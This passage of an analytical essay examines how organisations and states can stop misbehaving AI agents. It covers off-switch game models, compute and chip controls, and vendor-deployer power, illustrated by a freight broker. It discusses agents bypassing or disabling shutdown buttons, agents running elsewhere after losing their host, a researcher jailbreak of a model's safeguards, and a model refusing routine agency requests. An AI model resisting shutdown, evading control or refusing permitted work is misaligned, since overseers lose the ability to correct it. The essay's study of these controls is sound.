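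power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

One of Emerson's examples is a group of home builders who can borrow from only one lender. The lender has power over each of them, even if it never makes an unwelcome demand. They would welcome another lender, whose arrival would reduce that power.

The broker depends on its agents because they add $60,000 a month to its earnings and switching would cost it $10,000 a month. Together these make up the $70,000 monthly loss it would tolerate. The agents depend on the broker for the bank account and the credentials. Emerson argues that when two sides depend on each other equally, their powers do not cancel out, because each can still do the other serious harm. He calls the difference between the two powers a power advantage.

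Emerson's measure of dependence includes how much a party cares. By that measure, an agent that doesn't care about keeping its job would hardly depend on the broker, even if it could not pay a forged invoice without the broker's bank account. His theory explains why threats give the broker power, but leaves out the broker's ability to stop the agent from acting whether or not it cares.

Emerson expects unequal relationships to be unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then tries to reduce it. The weaker side can learn to want less from the relationship, find alternatives, give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or limit the stronger side's alternatives. Emerson connects the last option with coalitions, such as workers forming a union so that the employer must deal with them together.

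The broker can do most of this. For example, it can turn down business that only its agents could handle and make sure those agents have no working credentials anywhere else. It can also keep its staff in practice by having them book some of the loads themselves. If that cut the cost of switching from $120,000 to $24,000, the broker would tolerate diversion of only $62,000 a month instead of $70,000. Giving the agents more reason to value the relationship is riskier, since they might then resist losing it.

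Without such precautions, the broker may grow more dependent on its agents even while they behave perfectly. After two good years, the people who knew how to book trucks may have left, and the carriers may deal only with the software. If the broker could then earn $25,000 a month without its agents, and switching would cost $300,000, its floor would be zero, even though it would still own the same assets.

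### Whether an agent would accept the off switch

Incapacitation fails if the agent can disable the means of stopping it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their game has a human and a robot that is considering some action. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a range of possibilities with probabilities attached. The robot can

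- act at once, bypassing the switch, which gives U;
- propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or
- switch itself off, which gives 0.

The robot aims to maximise the human's benefit. A rational human will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when it is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. The advantage of waiting over its next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

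E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0).

The amount on the left is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the amount on the right is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Neither can be negative. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both are positive, and waiting is strictly best.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will agree, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5, only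 slightly more than the 40 from booking at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show what happens when the human makes mistakes. They imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

π′ measures how much likelier the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain, or when the human's choices follow the value of the action more closely. A robot that is certain what the human wants will wait only for a perfectly rational human. But designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also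 acknowledge that, in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

Small changes to the model can remove the reason to wait. In the example where Rob is confident, asking gains only 0.5, so Rob would do better to book at once if asking had a downside larger than that. The same is true if Rob misunderstands more than about 1.2 percent of Alice's answers. Neth argues that such misunderstandings are realistic, and that some agents might not value information at all. An agent designed to give special weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. An agent may also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, since perfect updating is too hard to compute in general.

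The robot may also know things that the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant obtains code to delete a user's files. The code works on only one version of the computer's operating system, either the old or the new. The user knows which version the computer has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely.

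| Computer's version | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best plan therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though the user is rational and the assistant is designed only to help. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the human more information can make the assistant ask less often. For a broker whose agents see thousands of prices that its staff do not, unequal information is a more realistic difficulty than an irrational human.

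All these models still assume that the robot works for the human's benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the economics of employment, where the employee has separate interests from the start. But the residual bound is supposed to hold after incentives have failed, when the broker cannot assume that its agents are trying to help it.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if a programming error has given the robot the wrong goal. In Carey's example, the robot has a 90 percent chance of pursuing the right goal and a 10 percent chance of pursuing one with a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of the faulty cases, the robot ignores an instruction to shut down and the human loses 50. This happens 5 percent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions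 they give.

Carey then supposes that the programmers have hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, whatever its goal. The human now has a plan that gains 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the situation where the human can press the button, the human again loses on average.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably solve this. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have earned by continuing, it lets the button be pressed when avoiding it would bring even a small loss, but avoids the button when that would bring a small gain. Carey suggests such a gain is realistic because the robot might find another use for the button's hardware.

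Carey concludes that the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues "are no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends systems whose safety depends on one small, carefully checked component instead of on everything the robot believes and values. For the broker, that component might be the staff's bank login, as long as the payment agent cannot change it or make payments some other way.

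## Compute and energy: who can switch an agent off

Cutting off an agent's computers or electricity stops everything it does, not only its payments. Compute is therefore the best asset to withdraw if the agent can run in only one place. Whether it can run elsewhere depends on how much hardware it needs and who else has its weights.

### From the weights to the power supply

When the broker's booking agent chooses a truck, the broker's software sends the details over the internet to a data centre. Accelerators there (chips built to do many simple calculations at once) use the model's weights to compute an answer and send it back. Someone could stop the agent at any of these layers, but the speed and side effects depend on the layer. The times below are rough and assume the people in charge want to act.

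| Layer | Who can stop the agent | How quickly | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor, if nobody else has a copy | Minutes, by refusing requests | One customer's agents if the vendor blocks an account; every agent using the model if it withdraws the model |
| Accelerators | Whoever has the machines, usually a cloud company or the vendor | Minutes, once staff know which machines to stop | Other jobs on the same machines |
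| Data centre | The site's operator | Minutes to hours for an orderly shutdown | Every customer in the building |
| Network | The cloud company or the site's operator | Seconds to minutes | One account or the whole site, depending on the connection; the machines keep calculating |
| Power | The site's operator or the power company | Seconds at a switch, longer if backup generators start | Everything on the circuit |

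Stopping only one agent requires good records. A technician can't tell by looking at a row of machines which one is running a freight broker's agent, but the cloud company can look up the broker's account. Without such records, staff would have to stop other customers' work too. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 that took down the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the trading platform Robinhood within minutes. The Bitcoin and Ethereum networks kept working because they run on many independent computers. An agent with copies on many hosts would be similarly hard to stop from one building.

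Different companies often control different layers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. Wu describes Bitcoin mining companies that provide a building, cooling and electricity for AI companies that bring their own chips. The mining company can cut the power to all the chips, but only the AI company can single out one agent to switch off.

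Wu puts the wait for a connection to the electricity grid at three to five years, so a company that lost a large site could not quickly build another. Replacing a single server would not involve this delay, because it needs no new connection.

### Why compute is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties of compute make it easier for governments to control than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI also needs.

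Compute is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators draws more than 25 megawatts. Compute is also excludable. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing the main type of data-centre accelerator. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

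Algorithms, like weights, are harder to control than compute because they are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. They rate compute high on all four properties, but trained models high only on concentration, medium on excludability and low on the other two.

Governments that want to influence the development of the most advanced AI can concentrate on large sites, but a principal has to keep one agent off every computer it could use. Sastry and colleagues suggest that running a single copy of a trained model might take only a few dozen chips. They accept that controls on compute work less well against small deployments, especially when the weights are readily available.

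### The four properties in late 2026

The largest sites have become even easier to find. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated in November that the computers at New Carlisle, a site linked to Anthropic and Amazon, could draw 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 came next at 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about 80 percent of such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

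Epoch estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that its records covered only 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. Smaller sites are harder to find. Based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues, 64 H100s would draw about 82 kilowatts, roughly 1/12,700 of New Carlisle's capacity. An outsider who finds such a site in satellite pictures still can't see what is running inside.

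Sastry and colleagues also warned that compute would be harder to detect if developers could spread training over many sites. In early 2026, according to Wu, more than 70 independent operators together trained a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights, that matched commercially used open-weight models on standard tests. Training it did not require one giant building, though the model is still far from the most advanced AI.

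Whoever has the machine can still keep others from using it, even if the law intended someone else to have it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American rules prohibited this, but the people who received the chips could decide what to run on them.

Chips are easy to count only if their owners report them honestly. The network io.net, which rents out computing power from many owners, lists 327,000 registered devices, but Wu found that only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The registered total includes old registrations and devices from a period in 2024 when fake sign-ups inflated the count.

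Nvidia also has a growing competitor. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes new export limits. Shipment counts don't measure how powerful the chips are. Even if one company made every new chip, refusing to sell more would not stop an agent running on chips it had already sold.

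### Open-weight models and small machines

An agent is harder to cut off from compute if anyone can download its model and run it on their own hardware. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI used an index that combines many test results to compare these open-weight models with closed ones, whose vendors keep the weights. They found that since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

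The lag varies by period and skill. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in which the lag was about seven months.

A vendor that withdraws its best model therefore removes an advantage of several months. That may stop an agent from doing something that only the newest models can do, but it would do little against an agent that books overpriced trucks, since older models can do that too.

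Some fairly capable models also need little hardware. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025. Its roughly 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits, so they would fit in the 80-gigabyte memory of one H100. The model scores 140.8 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 142.0 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading closed model from February 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash is smaller, with 35 billion weights, but scores 144.9, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025, which scores 144.7. At four bits each, Qwen's weights take up 17.5 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. However, Epoch tested the version that Alibaba runs on its servers, and a compressed copy might do worse. The scores are also uncertain by several points in either direction.

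### How fast the hardware requirement could fall

Suppose a task takes 64 accelerators today. If better methods make AI r times as efficient each year, the number needed for the same task after t years is

accelerators needed = 64 / rᵗ.

If efficiency triples every year, the task needs 64/27, or about 2.4, accelerators after three years. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the task needs 64/216, or about 0.3, so one accelerator would be more than enough.

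| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until one accelerator is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 1) | 64 | 64 | 64 | Never |
| Threefold | 21.3 | 7.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 years |
| Sixfold | 10.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 years |
| Fiftyfold | 1.3 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 1.1 years |

The sixfold rate is the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same method to find how much capability extra training compute adds. They attributed the remaining improvement in leading models over time to better methods and converted it into the compute those methods saved.

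This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how much extra compute helps, and Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three groups of Meta's models. The estimates from these groups are that the compute needed falls fourfold, fivefold and, for the newest group, twentyfold a year. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The task might therefore still need 64 accelerators in three years, or it might need only one in little more than a year.

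Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model, but an agent that has lost its host needs hardware to run a finished one. A training method that produces an equally large model with less compute would not help the agent. But developers can also train a small model for longer, which takes more compute at first and less to run the model afterward. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger models and are often small enough to suit someone with little hardware. The sixfold rate is therefore only a rough guide to how many machines an agent will need, and faster chips would reduce that number further.

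If the booking agent needs 64 accelerators, it can't easily keep running after the broker closes its cloud account, because somebody would have to supply that much expensive hardware. If it needs only one, it could run in many more places, provided that a copy could get there and someone paid for the machine. The broker could then no longer rely on cutting off compute to limit its losses. The broker could still cancel the agent's passwords for the bank and the booking sites, which work the same way whatever the model's size.

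### Checks on customers

Cloud companies can refuse dangerous customers only if they know who their customers are. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers export controls, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The rule is meant to stop companies that are not allowed to buy these chips from renting them in other countries.

*Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that use the restricted chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to a company based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied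 by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked sites together towards this limit.

Suppliers must also ask whether a foreign data centre has restricted customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre won't answer, Katten warns, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Companies that already provide more than the limit have 90 days from that date to get a licence.

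The main argument for the rule is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were enough. The rule may also be hard to enforce. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* notes that some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, despite the existing controls.

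Even if the rule works as intended, it will catch few misbehaving agents. An agent that needs 64 H100s uses less than a tenth of the limit. The checks also cover who the customer is and who owns it, not how its software behaves. A cloud company that checked the freight broker would find an ordinary American business, even if the agents were stealing from the broker.

### Locating chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them to a prohibited destination. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. The version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment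 to impose the requirement.

The bill allows several methods, including inspections, company declarations and electronic pings. In a typical ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, since no signal travels faster than light.

Supporters say location checks would help officials catch smugglers without blocking legitimate sales. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, argues that the government could then approve more exports. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview that makes this objection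 look weaker. In it, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that chip tracking was feasible, though they put nothing in writing.

Townhall's article objects on commercial grounds that the proposal could drive chip buyers to China. It compares the proposal to a 1998 law that tightened export controls on American satellites, which led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. Huawei's growing shipments fit this concern, but they came before any location requirement, so they can't show how much difference one would make.

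Another criticism is that the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. A smuggler who knew the date could return the chips before the inspectors arrived, or remove other evidence.

For a principal with a harmful agent, the more basic limitation is that a location check doesn't stop a chip from working or reveal anything about the software on it. An agent could misuse a chip that was where it should be.

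### Limits built into the hardware

A chip with its own controls could restrict what people do with it even after it is sold or stolen. Sastry and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could limit how fast chips communicate with one another, so that nobody could combine too many for a large training run. They also discuss letting someone enforce rules on a chip remotely, or requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. These proposals were exploratory, some needed basic research first, and Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether any were desirable. The March text of the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify whether chips have been diverted, but not a way to turn them off.

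Remote enforcement is the most relevant to AI agents because, unlike a customer check or a location check, it could stop a chip even if the person who had it refused to cooperate. But whoever held that power could use it against legitimate owners, and an attacker who obtained it could shut down many businesses at once. Sastry and colleagues warn more generally that controls on compute could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power. They also expect people to look for ways around the controls.

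Limits on communication between chips would do little to stop an agent, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. To protect privacy, Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls. That would spare ordinary users, but also an agent that could run on a single chip.

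## Control split between model vendors and the organizations that deploy agents

The model vendor can stop the freight broker's agents by refusing their requests, and the broker can stop them by cancelling their credentials. Neither company needs the other's consent. The vendor's power gives outsiders some protection against agents that the broker can't or won't stop. It also puts the broker at risk, because the vendor can stop agents that are working well.

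### What each company decides

A contract between a vendor and a deployer may set prices, notice periods and forbidden uses. The company that controls an asset makes many of the later decisions about it.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it could mean for the freight broker |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | Vendor | All three agents stop until the broker finds another model |
| Changes to the model | Vendor | The booking agent may choose different carriers under the same instructions |
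| When to retire a model | Vendor | The broker must move its agents to another model and test them again |
| Usage rules | Vendor | A job the broker wants done may break the rules |
| Safeguards that block requests | Vendor | An agent may fail to do harmless work |
| Data | Deployer | The pricing agent sees only the customer records that the broker opens to it |
| Credentials | Deployer | An agent without a password can't log in to the booking site |
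| Permissions | Deployer | The payment agent may need a person's approval above a set amount |
| Funds | Deployer | The payment agent can spend only what is in its account |

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines makes most of the vendor's decisions itself.

When a contract term is ambiguous, the vendor can act on its own reading because it controls access to the model. AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. A broker that uses the models only to book trucks is plainly not doing that. The case would be less clear if the broker trained a pricing model on their answers and sold it to other brokers. A court might eventually settle the question, but the vendor could cut off the broker's access before then.

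Large customers can negotiate more specific terms. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a custom agreement with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the agreement limited how much notice OpenAI could give and allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. The agreement apparently also left OpenAI free to withhold new models from Cursor, since OpenAI announced that it would do so.

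### Sharing an output of 100

A company that can stop another's work can ask for a larger share of what they earn together. The Shapley value, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use in their café model, roughly estimates that share. It is the amount a company adds to the output when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a deployer and a vendor together produce output worth 100 after costs, and neither can produce anything alone. Whoever joins second adds the whole 100. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets the average of 0 and 100, which is 50.

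Now add a second vendor whose model is just as good. The deployer needs only one of them, so there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Who adds the 100 |
|---|---|
| Deployer, vendor A, vendor B | Vendor A |
| Deployer, vendor B, vendor A | Vendor B |
| Vendor A, deployer, vendor B | Deployer |
| Vendor B, deployer, vendor A | Deployer |
| Vendor A, vendor B, deployer | Deployer |
| Vendor B, vendor A, deployer | Deployer |

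The deployer gets four-sixths of 100, or 66.7, and each vendor gets 16.7. More generally, the deployer adds everything unless it arrives first, so with n interchangeable vendors its share is

deployer's share = 100 × n/(n + 1).

Three vendors would give it 75, and four would give it 80.

A cloud owner changes the result if the work can run only on its machines. With one vendor, all three companies are then essential, so whichever arrives last adds the full 100. Each company arrives last in a third of the possible orders of arrival, so each gets 33.3.

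| Companies involved | Deployer | Each vendor | Cloud owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 50 | 50 | none |
| Two interchangeable vendors | 66.7 | 16.7 | none |
| One vendor and an essential cloud owner | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Two interchangeable vendors and an essential cloud owner | 41.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |

In the last row, the second vendor helps the cloud owner as much as it helps the deployer. So a broker that signs up with two vendors may gain less than it expects if both run their models on the same company's machines.

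Real vendors are rarely interchangeable. If the deployer could produce 100 with vendor A but only 80 with vendor B, the shares would be 63.3 for the deployer, 23.3 for A and 13.3 for B. The Shapley value is also not a forecast of prices. Two identical vendors might undercut each other until neither made a profit, leaving the deployer with nearly everything, which is more than its share in the table.

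### Who can still stop the work

A deployer with only one model vendor loses all its output if that vendor refuses service, but a deployer with two interchangeable vendors loses none if one refuses, because it can use the other. The second vendor therefore frees the deployer from hold-up, the risk that a vendor will demand more money once the deployer has come to rely on it. It also means that neither vendor can stop the deployer's agents by itself.

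The broker is as protected as before because it can still cancel its agents' credentials. But it has little financial reason to stop a pricing agent whose false promises hurt only shippers, so outsiders may lose some protection. A vendor that learned of the promises might refuse to serve the broker, but the broker could switch to another vendor the same day.

Vendors could stop a dishonest broker by agreeing to refuse the same customers, but such an agreement would also let them demand more from honest brokers. If two vendors always acted together, they would bargain like one, and the deployer's share would fall from 66.7 back to 50.

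Hart and Moore's objection to giving several parties a veto applies to control of a single asset. Suppose a vendor and a cloud company must both agree before anyone can use a server. If the vendor alone decided, every group that could use the server before still could, because those groups all included the vendor. Some groups without the cloud company could now use it too. Nobody would have less reason to invest, and some people would have more.

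This argument covers only the value of investment, not the harm that a second veto might prevent. Suppose three companies can each stop an agent, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing that it is defrauding shippers. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. But if each also has a 5 percent chance in a given year of wrongly stopping a harmless agent, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 percent, which makes the agent harder to rely on.

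### When vendors cut off customers

Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later, according to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major model launch. The newsletter describes both decisions as enforcing Anthropic's ban on building competing systems. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, which Anthropic seems to have restricted because of who might buy it. In both cases, Anthropic could cut off the customer's access to Claude, and the customer's only option was to switch to another vendor.

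The dispute between OpenAI and Cursor also began with a change of owner. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave Cursor 76 days to prepare.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central, the admission was about using OpenAI's models to generate training data, which Musk called standard industry practice.

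Cursor appears to have been well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that, according to Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, they served about 5 percent of its user traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, and traffic doesn't show how many customers chose Cursor because it offered every leading model. But other vendors were available. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* quotes an Anthropic co-founder promising to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor.

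According to International Business Times, individual developers could also get around the cutoff by using their own OpenAI accounts inside Cursor or by reaching the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI could end its contract with Cursor without ending its contracts with Cursor's users. A vendor that wanted to stop a particular agent would have to close all of these routes.

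### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A vendor can also lose the ability to serve its customers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to a small group of trusted organizations. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order required it to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

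The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so research by one of Anthropic's distributors led to the suspension.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted export controls on the model on 30 June, 18 days after it became unavailable. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted them after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access returned on 1 July on Anthropic's services and later through the cloud companies. The government had already approved access to Mythos 5 for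 some US organizations on 26 June.

A deployer using Fable 5 had no say in any of this, even if its agents had done nothing wrong. It could switch to another model or wait. The restored version behaved differently because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests that look dangerous. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer's agent could get an answer from a different model partway through a job. Anthropic said it would notify the user when this happened.

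The suspension may have done little to stop the behaviour that prompted it. Anthropic says its tests showed that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, anyone cut off from Fable 5 could have continued the same work with another model.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

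The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, began using a special version of Claude in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. In July, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not enforce this policy by technical means. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used the model, and could not access it once it was running in a national security system. It could sue over a forbidden use or refuse to supply later models, but it could not switch off the copy the department already had.

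In late 2025, the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the government or the department's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national security, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

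Of the two threats, excluding Anthropic from other customers' business would have weakened its outside option, and compelling it to supply Claude would have removed its right to refuse at all. A state that is also a customer can therefore change the legal rights that ordinary customers have to bargain over.

Anthropic refused on 26 February, after repeatedly offering to help the department move to another vendor. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a little-known site's summary of a later court opinion, says that the department ordered its staff on 6 March to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.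 According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic complained that the department was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it. The deadline suggests that the department could not stop using Claude immediately, though it doesn't show how long removal took.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though it agreed that the department could choose its own vendors. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s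 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the majority read this law as not requiring a malicious motive, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

The two courts also emphasised different kinds of control. The district court stressed that Anthropic had no access to Claude after delivery. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the department considered authorised. Both points can be true, because a vendor that cannot alter an installed copy may still decide how to train the next version.

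Unlike a contract, restrictions trained into a model or built around it can also take effect without anyone going to court. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court found no sign that Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously or carelessly, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The appeals court nevertheless counted refusals at one agency, apparently the same ones, as evidence that Claude might fail during a military operation.

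On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

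### Websites that can refuse an agent

Agents also depend on the websites where they work. Suppose the broker has an account on an online marketplace for trucks. The marketplace might let the broker's staff search and book but forbid software from doing so on their behalf. The booking agent would then be useless there, even though the broker and the vendor both wanted it to run.

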